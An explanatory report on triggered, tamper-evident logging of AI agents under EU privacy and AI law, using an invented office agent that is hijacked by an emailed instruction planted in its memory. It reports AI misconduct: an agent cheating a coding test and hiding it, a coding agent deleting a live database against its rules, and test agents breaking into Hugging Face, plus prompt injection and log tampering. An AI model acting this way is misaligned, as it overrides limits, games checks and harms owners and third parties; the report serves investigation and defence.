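# Triggered, tamper-evident logging of AI agents under privacy law

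## Agents, logs and personal data: what the reader needs first

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. Organisations give agents real permissions, so an agent's mistakes can have effects outside the conversation, such as a wrong payment or a file sent to a stranger. An *incident* is an event in which the use or failure of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. After an incident, somebody has to work out what the agent did, on whose authority and why, which requires a log.

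*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's computing assets, with each entry describing one event. If an agent answers letters, its log will contain them unless someone has arranged otherwise, and European privacy law limits how much of that content an organisation may keep and for how long. One response is to keep records selectively, using triggers. A *trigger* is a condition fixed in advance that, when met, makes recording or longer retention mandatory. The organisation that holds the log may also be the one its contents could harm most, so engineers try to make logs *tamper-evident*, which means that anyone who checks can detect whether entries were changed, deleted or reordered. Tamper evidence does not prevent such changes. Much of the practical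 experience with these two ideas comes from outside AI, in the public logs that browsers require for website certificates and in European data protection authorities' decisions on logs that organisations kept too long or too poorly.

### An office agent over forty days

In an invented example, a firm's office agent reads mail, queries a customer database and issues refunds. It does 2,000 tasks a day, each task takes 30 steps, and each step adds a 6 kB entry to the log. That makes 60,000 entries and about 360 MB a day.

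On day 1, the agent opens an email in which an outsider has planted an instruction, and saves the instruction to its memory. On day 12, it sends 400 customer records to an outside address. The firm learns of this on day 40. If it has kept everything, its log by then holds 2.4 million entries in roughly 14 GB, which would fit on a phone, so disk space is not a problem.

### What an agent consists of

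*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The LLM, or large language model, takes in text and produces text, but it cannot send an email on its own. The code around it, usually called the runtime, receives messages, assembles the text that goes to the model, reads the model's reply and carries out any action requested in the reply. Tools are programs that the runtime can call, each with defined inputs, such as a name to search for in a database. Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one task to the next. In the agents that Pirch and colleagues studied, it is a set of plain text files.

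When a customer emails to request a refund, the runtime sends the model the email, the history of the exchange, any relevant memory and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a database lookup. The runtime performs the lookup, appends the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model, which may then return a tool call to issue the refund. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit. The runtime then sends the customer an answer.

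Everything the model causes to happen through this loop passes through the runtime, so the runtime is the natural place to write the log. But the runtime is often a poor place to store the log. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents write to a simple text file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. They attacked four widely used agents and tampered with the log files of three, only by exchanging messages with the agent.

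In the office example, the agent's memory allows an instruction to cause harm days after it arrives. The same researchers warn that maliciously injected data can persist when an agent condenses its memory and can influence what the agent does later. The harmful task on day 12 may therefore contain no suspicious email. The instruction arrived eleven days earlier, through a task that looked harmless, and reached the model on day 12 as part of the agent's own notes.

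### Who holds the pieces

At least five parties hold some of the record. The *deployer* is the organisation that puts the agent to use, here the firm, and it has the runtime's log, the memory files and the permission settings. The *developer*, the organisation that builds the agent, has the source code and version history, and decided what the log can capture. A user, such as an employee who gives the agent a task, has the request and the reply, and can see as many of the steps in between as the settings allow.

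The model host, the company whose machines run the model, may hold more than any of them if it keeps what it receives. Since the runtime sends the full list of messages at each turn, a letter that the agent opens at step 3 goes to the host again at step 4 and every later step. Tool providers (the mail service, the database vendor, the payment company) see only the requests that reach them, but they keep their own records, which a hijacked runtime ordinarily could not rewrite. For day 12, the mail service's record of the recipient could well be the best independent evidence available.

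Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report on agents to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, divide the work of making agents auditable. They say agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. Deployers should adapt the logging to their setting and protect the log. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the audit trails coherent. This guidance gives no separate task to model developers or cloud platforms and does not mention tool providers, although an investigator may need records from all of them. The report's findings are not binding, and it describes them as exploratory.

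### One log entry, field by field

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, publishes a format for agent logs. The table shows how the firm might record the step on day 12 when the customer records left. The tool-call fields follow OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, and the fields that identify the agent and the model follow its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The authority and reasoning rows are additions to the tool-call format.

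| Field | Value | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Day 12, 14:07:31 | Metadata record |
| Agent and version | Office agent, version 2.3 | Metadata record |
| Task | Identifier shared by all 30 steps | Metadata record |
| Model | Model requested, and model that answered | Metadata record |
| Operation and tool | Execute tool: send email | Metadata record |
| Outcome | No error | Metadata record |
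| Authority | Who let the agent send mail, and for whom it was acting | Metadata record |
| Arguments | Recipient, subject, text, attached file with 400 customer records | Content record |
| Result | The mail service's reply | Content record |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model produced before it called the tool | Content record |

A *metadata record* is a short entry showing that an action took place. It gives the time, agent, tool, authority and outcome, but not the text handled. A *content record* contains the prompts, the reasoning traces, and what the runtime sent to tools and got back. The OpenTelemetry format makes recording a tool call's arguments and result optional, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. By default, software that follows the format should not record instructions, inputs or outputs. For live systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, the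 project recommends storing content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and including only a reference to it in the entry.

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* show the same exchange logged with content capture off and on. A user asks about the weather in Paris, and the model calls a weather tool. With capture off, the entries record the model, the tool's name, the amount of text in and out, and the reason the model stopped. A reader could not tell which city the user asked about. With capture on, the entries also include the question, the city and the answer (rainy, 57°F). The entry for the second model call repeats the original question, because the runtime sent the full list of messages again. A log that copied the list at every step could hold one customer's letter more than twenty times. The office example's figure of 6 kB a step assumes that each entry stores only what is new.

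The default setting would not help with day 12. The recipient's address is an argument of the tool call, so it belongs to the content record, which the default leaves out. Without the address, the entry for the leak looks like the entry for any routine reply, showing only that the agent sent an email and no error occurred.

The authority row poses a different kind of problem, because OpenTelemetry's entry for a tool call has no field for it. Even if there were a field, one name would not be enough, as Tallam (2026) explains in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. A person delegates to an agent that plans, which delegates to an agent that executes, which calls a tool that may in turn call another agent. Existing permission systems typically reduce this chain to the most recent caller. An entry that names only the office agent's account therefore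 shows whose credentials were used but not who requested the action. *Attribution* (establishing which agent acted, on whose authority, through what chain of causes, and who answers for it) requires both.

Even the model's identity is less certain than it appears in the table. OpenTelemetry cautions that an entry may not name the actual provider, because hosting platforms pass requests on to other companies' models.

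### Logging, monitoring and audit

Logging records events. Monitoring examines them while the agent runs, or very soon after, and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. An audit comes later. NIST's glossary describes it as an independent review of records and activities that checks whether controls are adequate and whether people followed the rules. The auditor may be internal or external to the organisation. Usage varies, however; Tallam, for example, uses "audit" to mean producing the evidence itself.

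Monitoring and logging affect privacy differently. A monitor on the firm's outgoing mail would have had to read the content but not store it. It could have counted 400 customer records in an attachment, blocked the message and discarded the text a second later. An investigator who arrives on day 40 can read only stored content. The firm in the example had logging, but no monitoring caught the leak during the 28 days that followed.

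### Hashes and signatures

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. NIST's glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given fingerprint, or to find two different inputs that produce the same one. Suppose the firm had hashed the entry in the table on day 12 and given the hash to an outsider. If an employee later altered the recipient's address, the altered entry would produce a different hash, and the outsider could show the mismatch. A hash stored in the same file as the entry gives little protection, because whoever edits the entry can also recompute the hash. Merkle trees extend the method to millions of entries at once.

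The holder of a private key can use it to create a *digital signature* on data. Anyone with the matching public key can then verify who signed the data and that it has not changed since. According to NIST's definitions of the term, a signature does not keep the content confidential. It also does not make the content true, because an attacker who controls the runtime and its key can sign a false entry.

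### Personal data and who answers for it

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines *personal data* as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identifiable indirectly, for example through a number or an online identifier. An office agent's content record contains a lot of personal data. Its metadata record also contains personal data when an entry includes an employee's account name or a customer number.

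The *controller* is whoever decides why and how personal data is processed. For the agent's log, that is the firm, regardless of who built the software. *Data minimisation* is the rule that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what is needed for the purpose. *Storage limitation* is the rule that data identifying people must be kept no longer than the purpose requires. Both rules depend on the purpose, so the firm must decide what its log is for before it can justify how much data the log holds or how long it keeps that data.

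The EU is revising parts of the regulation. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position for negotiations on the final text. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes.

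### The problem on day 40

The firm now wants to know why its agent sent the records. If the leak took one task and the planting of the instruction took another, 60 of the 2.4 million entries hold the core of the explanation. On day 1, nothing distinguished the first 30 of them from the rest of that day's 60,000. Pirch and colleagues conclude that logging must be selective because logs may contain sensitive user data, but the firm would have had to select entries before it knew what it was looking for. If it had kept everything to be safe, the same log would also hold the contents of 1,999 other tasks from day 12 alone, and of nearly 80,000 over the forty days, in which nothing went wrong. Those contents would include a customer's dispute over a bill, an employee's note about an illness, and letters from people who never knew that an agent would read them.

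## What a log must show to attribute an incident

To explain why the office agent sent 400 customer records to a stranger, an investigator has to find out which agent acted, under whose authority, what caused the act, and who is responsible for it. Each question needs different evidence, so a log can contain good evidence for one and be useless for another.

Identity is the easiest to record, and the metadata fields for agent, model and task cover it. The task identifier matters because a firm may run fifty copies of one agent at once. To show authority, the log must record the person or agent that assigned the task, the credential the agent used, and the purpose of that credential. The cause is harder to record because it lies largely in what the model received before it acted: the request, the documents it opened, its memory, and the results that tools returned. These are in the content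 record, so metadata alone will rarely explain why the agent acted as it did.

Even a perfect log would not settle who is responsible for the leak. With one, the investigator could prove that an outsider planted the instruction, that it sat in the agent's memory for eleven days, and that an administrator had allowed the agent to write to any address. The leak depended on all three, and on a runtime whose developer had let a stranger's words reach the model as the agent's own notes. A court, regulator or insurer would have to divide the blame according to what each party had a duty to do, what their contracts promised and what they could have foreseen, and most of that is outside the log. A good log can still narrow the dispute, for instance by clearing the employee whose account name appears on the entry.

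### Who asked the agent to act

An identifier names an agent. A service checks a credential, such as a password or an access token, before doing what the agent asks. If the service records only the credential, its log cannot distinguish between two agents that share it or show whether the agent that used it was supposed to have it.

Suppose an employee asks the office agent to chase unpaid invoices, and the agent hands the letter-writing to a sub-agent, which calls the mail tool. The mail service receives a valid token that belongs to the firm. Permission systems usually keep only the most recent caller, as Tallam observed, so the record no longer identifies the employee when the letter is sent. Each hand-over therefore needs a separate entry that records who delegated, to whom, for which task, with which permissions, and the identifier of the previous hand-over. An investigator can then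 trace the letter back to the employee. On day 12 the chain would probably lead to someone who had asked for something harmless. The mismatch between that request and the export of 400 records would be a sign that the instruction came from somewhere else.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026) draws on 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent should contain. It calls for records of delegation, messages between agents, memory reads and writes, and trust boundaries, the points where material from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. For the office agent, the memory entries matter most, because the write on day 1 and the read on day 12 are the only link between the two tasks. The paper notes that the logging articles of the EU's AI Act do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A log could apparently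 satisfy those articles without showing how the two tasks are linked.

Records are harder to match when they come from more than one organisation. The mail service numbers requests in its own way and doesn't use the firm's task identifier. Unless the firm sends that identifier with each request and both sides log it, an investigator has to match entries by time, account or content. Pustozerova and colleagues warn about delays and clocks that disagree. The office agent writes 60,000 entries a day, or one every 1.4 seconds on average, so a clock that is ten seconds off points to an entry about seven places from the right one. The other organisation may also be unwilling or unable to hand over its log, since that log holds personal data and trade secrets too.

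### What caused the act

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) offers the most developed scheme for sorting causes. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident from a pilot's error back through the conditions in the cockpit to the airline's practices. It proposes a similar chain for agents, with three kinds of cause.

*System factors* are properties of the agent that stay the same wherever it works: training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, included with every use) and the scaffolding (the runtime). One faulty system factor can cause a whole class of incidents, and it can be hard to identify even with full access. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial,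 had combined badly.

*Contextual factors* are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague or contradict other instructions, a tool may be broken or far more powerful than the job requires, and the information the agent reads may be false or malicious.

*Cognitive errors* are the causes closest to the harm. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and execution. A coding assistant that adds payments to a website might overlook existing code, misunderstand what a subscription is, choose a risky form for card numbers, or leave out error handling. The researchers use these labels for visible flaws in what an agent does and explicitly avoid assuming that it has a human-like mind.

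The leak on day 12 involves all three kinds of factor. The runtime presented stored notes to the model without marking where they came from (system), an outsider's email was in the inbox and the agent could write to anyone (contextual), and the model treated the planted note as an instruction from the firm (cognitive). Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between these categories are not sharp, and they advise putting a factor wherever it best helps someone find a fix.

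They then match 18 kinds of information with the causes each can help to identify. In condensed form:

| Source | Information | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | System prompts, scaffolding logs | Yes | – | – |
| Activity log | User prompts, external information such as web pages | – | Yes | – |
| Activity log | Reasoning traces, model responses and actions, log metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
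| Documentation and access | System documents, change logs, artefacts such as code | Yes | – | – |
| Documentation and access | Settings and model access, mainly for reconstruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool information | Version, permitted actions, instructions, access requirements, stored user data, state, errors | – | Yes | – |

Developers hold much of the evidence on system factors, so a deployer cannot obtain it by logging more. The column for cognitive errors has few ticks, and it seems too strict in leaving out external information, because nobody could show that an agent overlooked or misread a line in an email without having the email. In practice, to explain an agent's error, an investigator needs the material the agent was reading, which is also the material most likely to contain other people's private information. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers and deployers to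 keep complete logs by default, at least for a time.

### EchoLeak and the limits of the public record

Ezell and colleagues try the scheme on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot is an assistant with access to a user's mail and documents, and an email with hidden instructions could make it reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw, Microsoft fixed it, and both published accounts.

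From those accounts, an outsider can establish little more than the general course of events. Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch either the malicious input or the confidential data on its way out. The design of those filters is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were badly built, switched off or bypassed. The contextual factor was clearly an attacker's message in an inbox that Copilot could read, but the public record contains little about which messages would have worked.

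The cognitive error has two possible explanations, and there is no way to tell which is correct. Copilot's model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and complied anyway. The right fix depends on which happened. Marking more clearly where each piece of text comes from might fix the first problem, but it would do little for the second.

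To decide, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. They would also need Microsoft's documents on its defences before and after the patch. Ezell and colleagues argue that without these documents, outsiders cannot judge whether the patch was adequate or how much risk remains.

### Finding the agent and the step in a log

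Even with a full log, somebody has to find the entry that shows what caused the failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models can find it. Their Who&When dataset contains 184 labelled failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer a question, often by searching the web. One of the systems, Magentic-One, is a mature design built by hand, and an algorithm generated the other 126.

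Zhang and colleagues define fault counterfactually. Suppose a run failed, but would have succeeded if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones following from the correction. The pair (*i*, *t*) is then a *decisive error*. If a run contains several, they take the earliest. For the office agent, that would probably be the moment on day 1 when it saved a stranger's instruction. However, each log in Who&When covers a single attempt at a single question, so no method was tested on finding a cause in another task.

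Three experts labelled the logs by reading them and checking any web pages the agents had visited. This took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain and settled disagreements over some of those through discussion, so the dataset's "right answers" depend partly on negotiated judgement.

The researchers then had language models read each log whole, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly pick the half that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the hand-built system, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Agents are easier to identify partly because there are fewer of them than steps. A random guess is right one time in five among five agents, but only one time in fifty among fifty steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution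 in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that an agent usually acts several times in a run, so a method can choose the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent.

Methods have improved since, but step accuracy is still markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method compared in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026). EMFA, which models how an early error spreads into later steps, has the highest step accuracy on both parts of Who&When.

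Better test data may matter as much as better methods. *ReCast* (2026) uses Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one controlled error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the cases in which the error caused a failure. The cause is therefore known in advance, and experts don't have to negotiate it, but inserted errors may be tidier than natural ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several views of which steps caused a failure. That suits real incidents better, since the office leak needed both the planted note and the careless permission.

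An investigator may also not need the exact step. *DeFA* (2026) also reports how often a method lands within one or three steps of the error, and a window of three steps on either side leaves a person seven entries to read. On present evidence, these tools can suggest where to start reading, but their output should not count as proof of who or what was at fault. The experiments are also easier than real incidents in that the failure is a wrong answer and nobody has tampered with the log.

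### Reasoning traces as evidence

An agent's reasoning trace, written just before it acts, looks like an explanation of the act, and sometimes it is one. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent wrote in its trace that it planned to cheat on a coding test by skipping the checks.

The same literature also reports that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, so a trace can be plausible but wrong. Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues found that strong pressure on the trace, such as penalising a model for reasoning about cheating, can lead the model to hide the behaviour. To judge how much weight a trace deserves, an investigator therefore has to go back to the developer's files and find out how the model was trained.

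A trace is most useful as a lead. Suppose the trace from day 12 mentions a standing instruction to forward customer records. The investigator can look for that instruction in the memory files, find the log entry that records when it was written, and open the email from day 1. The explanation then has support independent of the trace. A stronger test is to rerun the task without the instruction in memory and see whether the agent still sends the records. This applies the counterfactual of Zhang and colleagues. It requires the same model version and settings, and many repetitions, because a model can behave differently from one run to the next.

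### The deleted database

In late April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task in a test environment. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and Railway, which hosted the database, both published accounts of the deletion.

PocketOS knew which agent had acted, because it had set the agent to work. Railway had less information. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the request carried a valid token and that the system honoured it as it would have honoured a request from a script. An investigator with only a record of that request could have identified the token but might never have suspected an AI agent.

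The token is also a poor record of what was authorised. It gave access to everything in the account. In a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, Crane says the company had created it only to add and remove web domains and had no idea that it could delete data. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process did not make the right choice of access obvious. The token therefore permitted the deletion, although both sides agree that nobody had asked for it. A log field recording the token's purpose would have shown the mismatch.

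The best-known evidence of the cause is a text the agent wrote afterwards, when Crane wanted an explanation. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent admitted breaking the safety rules in its system prompt and guessing that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Because the model produced this text after the event and on request, it is weaker evidence than a trace from the moment of the act. Anyone with the system prompt can check the part about the rules, but there is no such document for checking the part about the guess.

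Even the outcome was unclear for a while. Crane wrote, in a post saved on Readwise, that the latest recoverable backup was three months old. Abdelwahab reports that Railway has since recovered all the data, and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface. The AI Incident Database report still describes PocketOS as rebuilding its bookings from payment records and emails.

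None of this produced agreement about blame, although the dispute was not over what the agent had done. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Crane held Cursor and Claude responsible, while commenters online blamed Crane.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. Using its own AI tools, the company rebuilt the timeline in hours, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. It still did not know which model was behind the attack, and it did not name an operator.

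The operator was OpenAI, which did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability.

The match had come the day before, and OpenAI's later technical report explains how. After an alert about other activity, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials in its own response. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside storage account. On this account, no common task identifier joined the two companies' logs, and the link emerged only when they compared the traces that both had happened to find.

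Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. While stopping the intrusion, the company retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had used. It reconstructed the actions from those logs and matched them with its own. Without the outside logs, it would have had only its own records of the attack.

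Names and credentials misled more than they helped. Many of OpenAI's test workloads shared one credential for an internal software store, so a log sorted by credential could not have separated one agent from another. At Hugging Face, the agents used exposed credentials that belonged to ordinary users, so an entry naming a user would have pointed to someone uninvolved. The name of the outside test system was also misleading. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face corrected its account of third parties on 30 July to say that an unknown party had set up the system and given it the name of an existing project. The timeline's summary refers to "the agent", but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later estimated that about 700 agents had taken part.

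Motive turned out to be the hardest thing to establish. Hugging Face inferred from the actions that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, and OpenAI's technical report also describes a search for solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), based on about 1,300 transcripts with reasoning traces, concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring worked. METR warns, however, that the record was incomplete and that some entries were false. The incident is the best case so far for keeping reasoning traces, since the actions alone had suggested a simpler motive, but it also shows that people who have the traces can still disagree about motive.

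OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a combination of impossible test tasks, models that persisted for a very long time, and agents whose messages drew in other agents. Hugging Face could not have found the first two in its own logs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to read complete transcripts and also to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data.

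By August, nobody disputed that OpenAI's models had taken the actions. Schneier asked why nobody was bringing charges against OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case to the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped from a lab. OpenAI maintains that the actions were unintended. Whether that is a defence depends on the law and on how carefully OpenAI ran the test, so it can't be determined from the 17,600 recovered actions alone.

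## Which events should trigger recording

Investigators could reconstruct the Hugging Face intrusion partly because useful traces happened to survive on several organisations' machines. A firm that does not want to depend on luck has to decide in advance which of its agent's actions it must log, and when the log should include the text the agent handled rather than just a note that something happened.

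### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger must specify a condition *C*, the content *R* to record, how far back the record reaches (*b*), and how long the firm must keep it (*d*). If *C* becomes true at time *t*, the log must hold *R* from time *t* − *b* until the task ends. For the office agent, *C* might be an outgoing message with more than ten customers' records attached, *R* the full content record, *b* one hour and *d* ninety days.

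Software must be able to check a trigger's condition while the agent runs. It can't check "the agent behaves suspiciously" unless somebody defines which measurement counts as suspicious. "Record bulk exports" gives a rough condition but leaves open whether the record includes the attachment.

The reach can be defined by links between tasks instead of by a length of time. With a reach of one hour, the firm would have kept the task that leaked the records on day 12 but lost the email from day 1. If the reach covered that task and any earlier task whose notes it read, the firm would have kept both, provided the older material still existed.

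A trigger preserves evidence without anyone having to look at it at the time, while an alert tells a person that something may be wrong. The same condition can set off both, but the thresholds should probably differ. Staff who receive dozens of alerts a day soon stop reading them, whereas preserving the records of dozens of tasks takes up nobody's attention. It does reduce the privacy of the people whose letters the firm now keeps.

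Random sampling keeps a fixed share of tasks, whatever happens in them. At 1%, the office firm would keep 20 tasks a day and have a one in 10,000 chance of keeping both the task that planted the instruction and the task that leaked the records. Sampling is more useful for checking the triggers. If a type of mistake occurs in one task in a thousand and sets off no trigger, a 1% sample has about a 55% chance of containing an example after forty days.

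### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act (EU, 2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and help deployers monitor its operation. The article does not specify which events serve these purposes. It also covers only high-risk systems, which probably excludes an agent that answers mail and issues refunds.

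The article sets a concrete minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

The rule on input data is in effect a trigger, because the mandatory log has to include a face only if the search produced a match. People who merely walked past need not appear in the log, but neither does a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise. An investigator could therefore use the mandatory log to examine a false match, but not a missed one.

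### Two draft standards

Standards bodies are trying to turn Article 12 into requirements that engineers can implement. The fullest list of triggers is in ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging. *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the version of the standard that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) released for comment, sorts the triggers into three groups.

| Group | Triggers |
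|---|---|
| Operation | Software errors, outlier inputs, potential attacks, user requests, outcomes of user requests, transmission of user information |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, out-of-domain inputs, model drift, logging for model development |
| Human oversight | Manual interventions and audits |

An outlier is an input far from the usual values, and an out-of-domain input is one the system was not built to handle. Model drift is a gradual change in how well a model performs.

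The draft requires providers, the organisations that supply the system, to consider risk when they decide which events to detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant events to log. They must also explain and justify their criteria in the technical documentation. A regulator could therefore ask why a provider left an event out, even though the draft gives no complete list for every kind of system.

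According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until the system is running, and the answer may change. But someone has to set the triggers in advance. A reasonable compromise is to revise the triggers periodically and keep every old version. Without the old versions, an investigator could not tell whether an entry is missing because nothing happened or because the trigger did not yet exist.

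VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association, describes what each log entry should contain. Much of that content concerns errors, including codes, severity, failed operations, retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. These details would help an engineer whose system has crashed, but they would be less useful for the leak on day 12, when the mail tool worked correctly and the log recorded no error.

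It is unclear whether ISO has published the final standard. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed it as under development in July. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from the German standards body DIN, calls the standard ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests the text is finished or nearly so, but still lists the German edition as a project. The trigger names in the table come from the November 2025 draft and may have changed.

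The other standard, prEN 18229-1, ties logging more closely to the AI Act and refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for technical detail. Its draft went out for comment in May 2026 as CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The draft groups events by why they are recorded: analysing hazardous situations, spotting possible substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and supporting the deployer. The provider still has to work out which events matter within each group.

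The draft defines an event unusually broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not occur. Several events can form a sequence or a causal chain. If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it, so in this case the nature of the harm determines the period *d*.

Two other definitions make the draft less useful for investigating agents. The draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and it counts property damage only when that damage can lead to one of those. A mistaken refund that costs only the firm money would probably not qualify. The draft defines traceability as being able to check from the logs that the system worked as the version placed on the market should, within its intended purpose. The office agent might pass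 that check on day 12, since sending mail and reading customer records are both part of its job.

### Lists written for agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is one person's draft proposing a logging format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard. Its claims about law and standards also need checking, because it places the AI Act's six-month retention rule in Article 12 and describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard about life-cycle processes.

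The format has seven types of action: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to another agent, escalations to a person or a higher authority, errors, and lifecycle events such as starting, stopping or changing the configuration. High-risk systems must write a log entry before the agent changes anything outside itself, moves money or delegates. A second entry records the result. An investigator can then distinguish an authorised action that failed from one that went ahead without any check.

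In Sharif's format, the entries hold fingerprints of a tool's inputs and outputs, and a firm that keeps the raw text has to store it in a separate system. An investigator with a copy of the email from day 12 could use its fingerprint to confirm that the agent had sent it, but the fingerprint alone would not reveal the address.

Pirch and colleagues treat the agent's runtime like the core of an operating system, and their list of events is closer to a security engineer's concerns. It includes accepted and rejected incoming messages, prompt construction, tool calls, permission checks, skill installation, credential access, memory updates, network requests and outgoing messages. A skill is an add-on that describes how to do a task and may include its own programs.

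The companion report to the Singapore Consensus instead lists what to record about whatever the agent does, from inputs to reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. This information is excellent for attribution. But if the items on the list were used as triggers, every one of the office agent's 60,000 daily steps would be recorded, because each step involves at least one of them.

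### What the older categories miss

The ISO/IEC 24970 draft covers all kinds of AI systems, but many of its triggers suit a classifier, a system that takes an input and returns a label or a score. A classifier goes wrong when its input is unusual, its output is wrong or biased, or its accuracy has dropped. An agent can receive an ordinary email and finish with a polite reply, yet do damage in the steps between.

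| Event | ISO/IEC 24970 draft | Sharif | Pirch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to memory | Not named | Only if a tool does it | Named |
| Using a credential | Not named | Optional detail of a tool call | Named |
| Starting a sub-agent | Not named | Named | Not named |
| Installing a tool | Not named | Configuration change, at most | Named |
| Sending data out | Closest: transmission of user information | Covered as an outside change | Named |
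| Spending money | Not named | Named for high-risk systems | Not named |
| Changing permissions | Not named | Configuration or trust-level change | Checks named, changes not |
| Disabling the log | Separate clause on anomalies in the logging component | A later entry must document a gap | Not named |

The draft does not exclude any of these. A provider could treat a memory write as a relevant event after assessing its risk, and the draft explicitly allows logs of handovers between AI systems. But a team that checked only the named triggers could overlook memory, where the office agent's problem began.

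The attacks by Pirch and colleagues suggest that these gaps matter in practice. They got unauthorised messages out of all four agents they tested. Tool calls could write directly into the memory of three agents, and the test did not apply to the fourth. An outsider could change the configuration of two agents just by talking to them. Installing skills is also risky. The researchers cite a February 2026 report by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal that documented hundreds of malicious skills.

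### Five tests for a trigger

Naming an event and keeping its content are separate decisions. Five questions help decide whether to keep the content: how bad the result can be, whether anyone can undo it, whether another party already holds a usable record, how often the event occurs, and how much personal data the record would capture.

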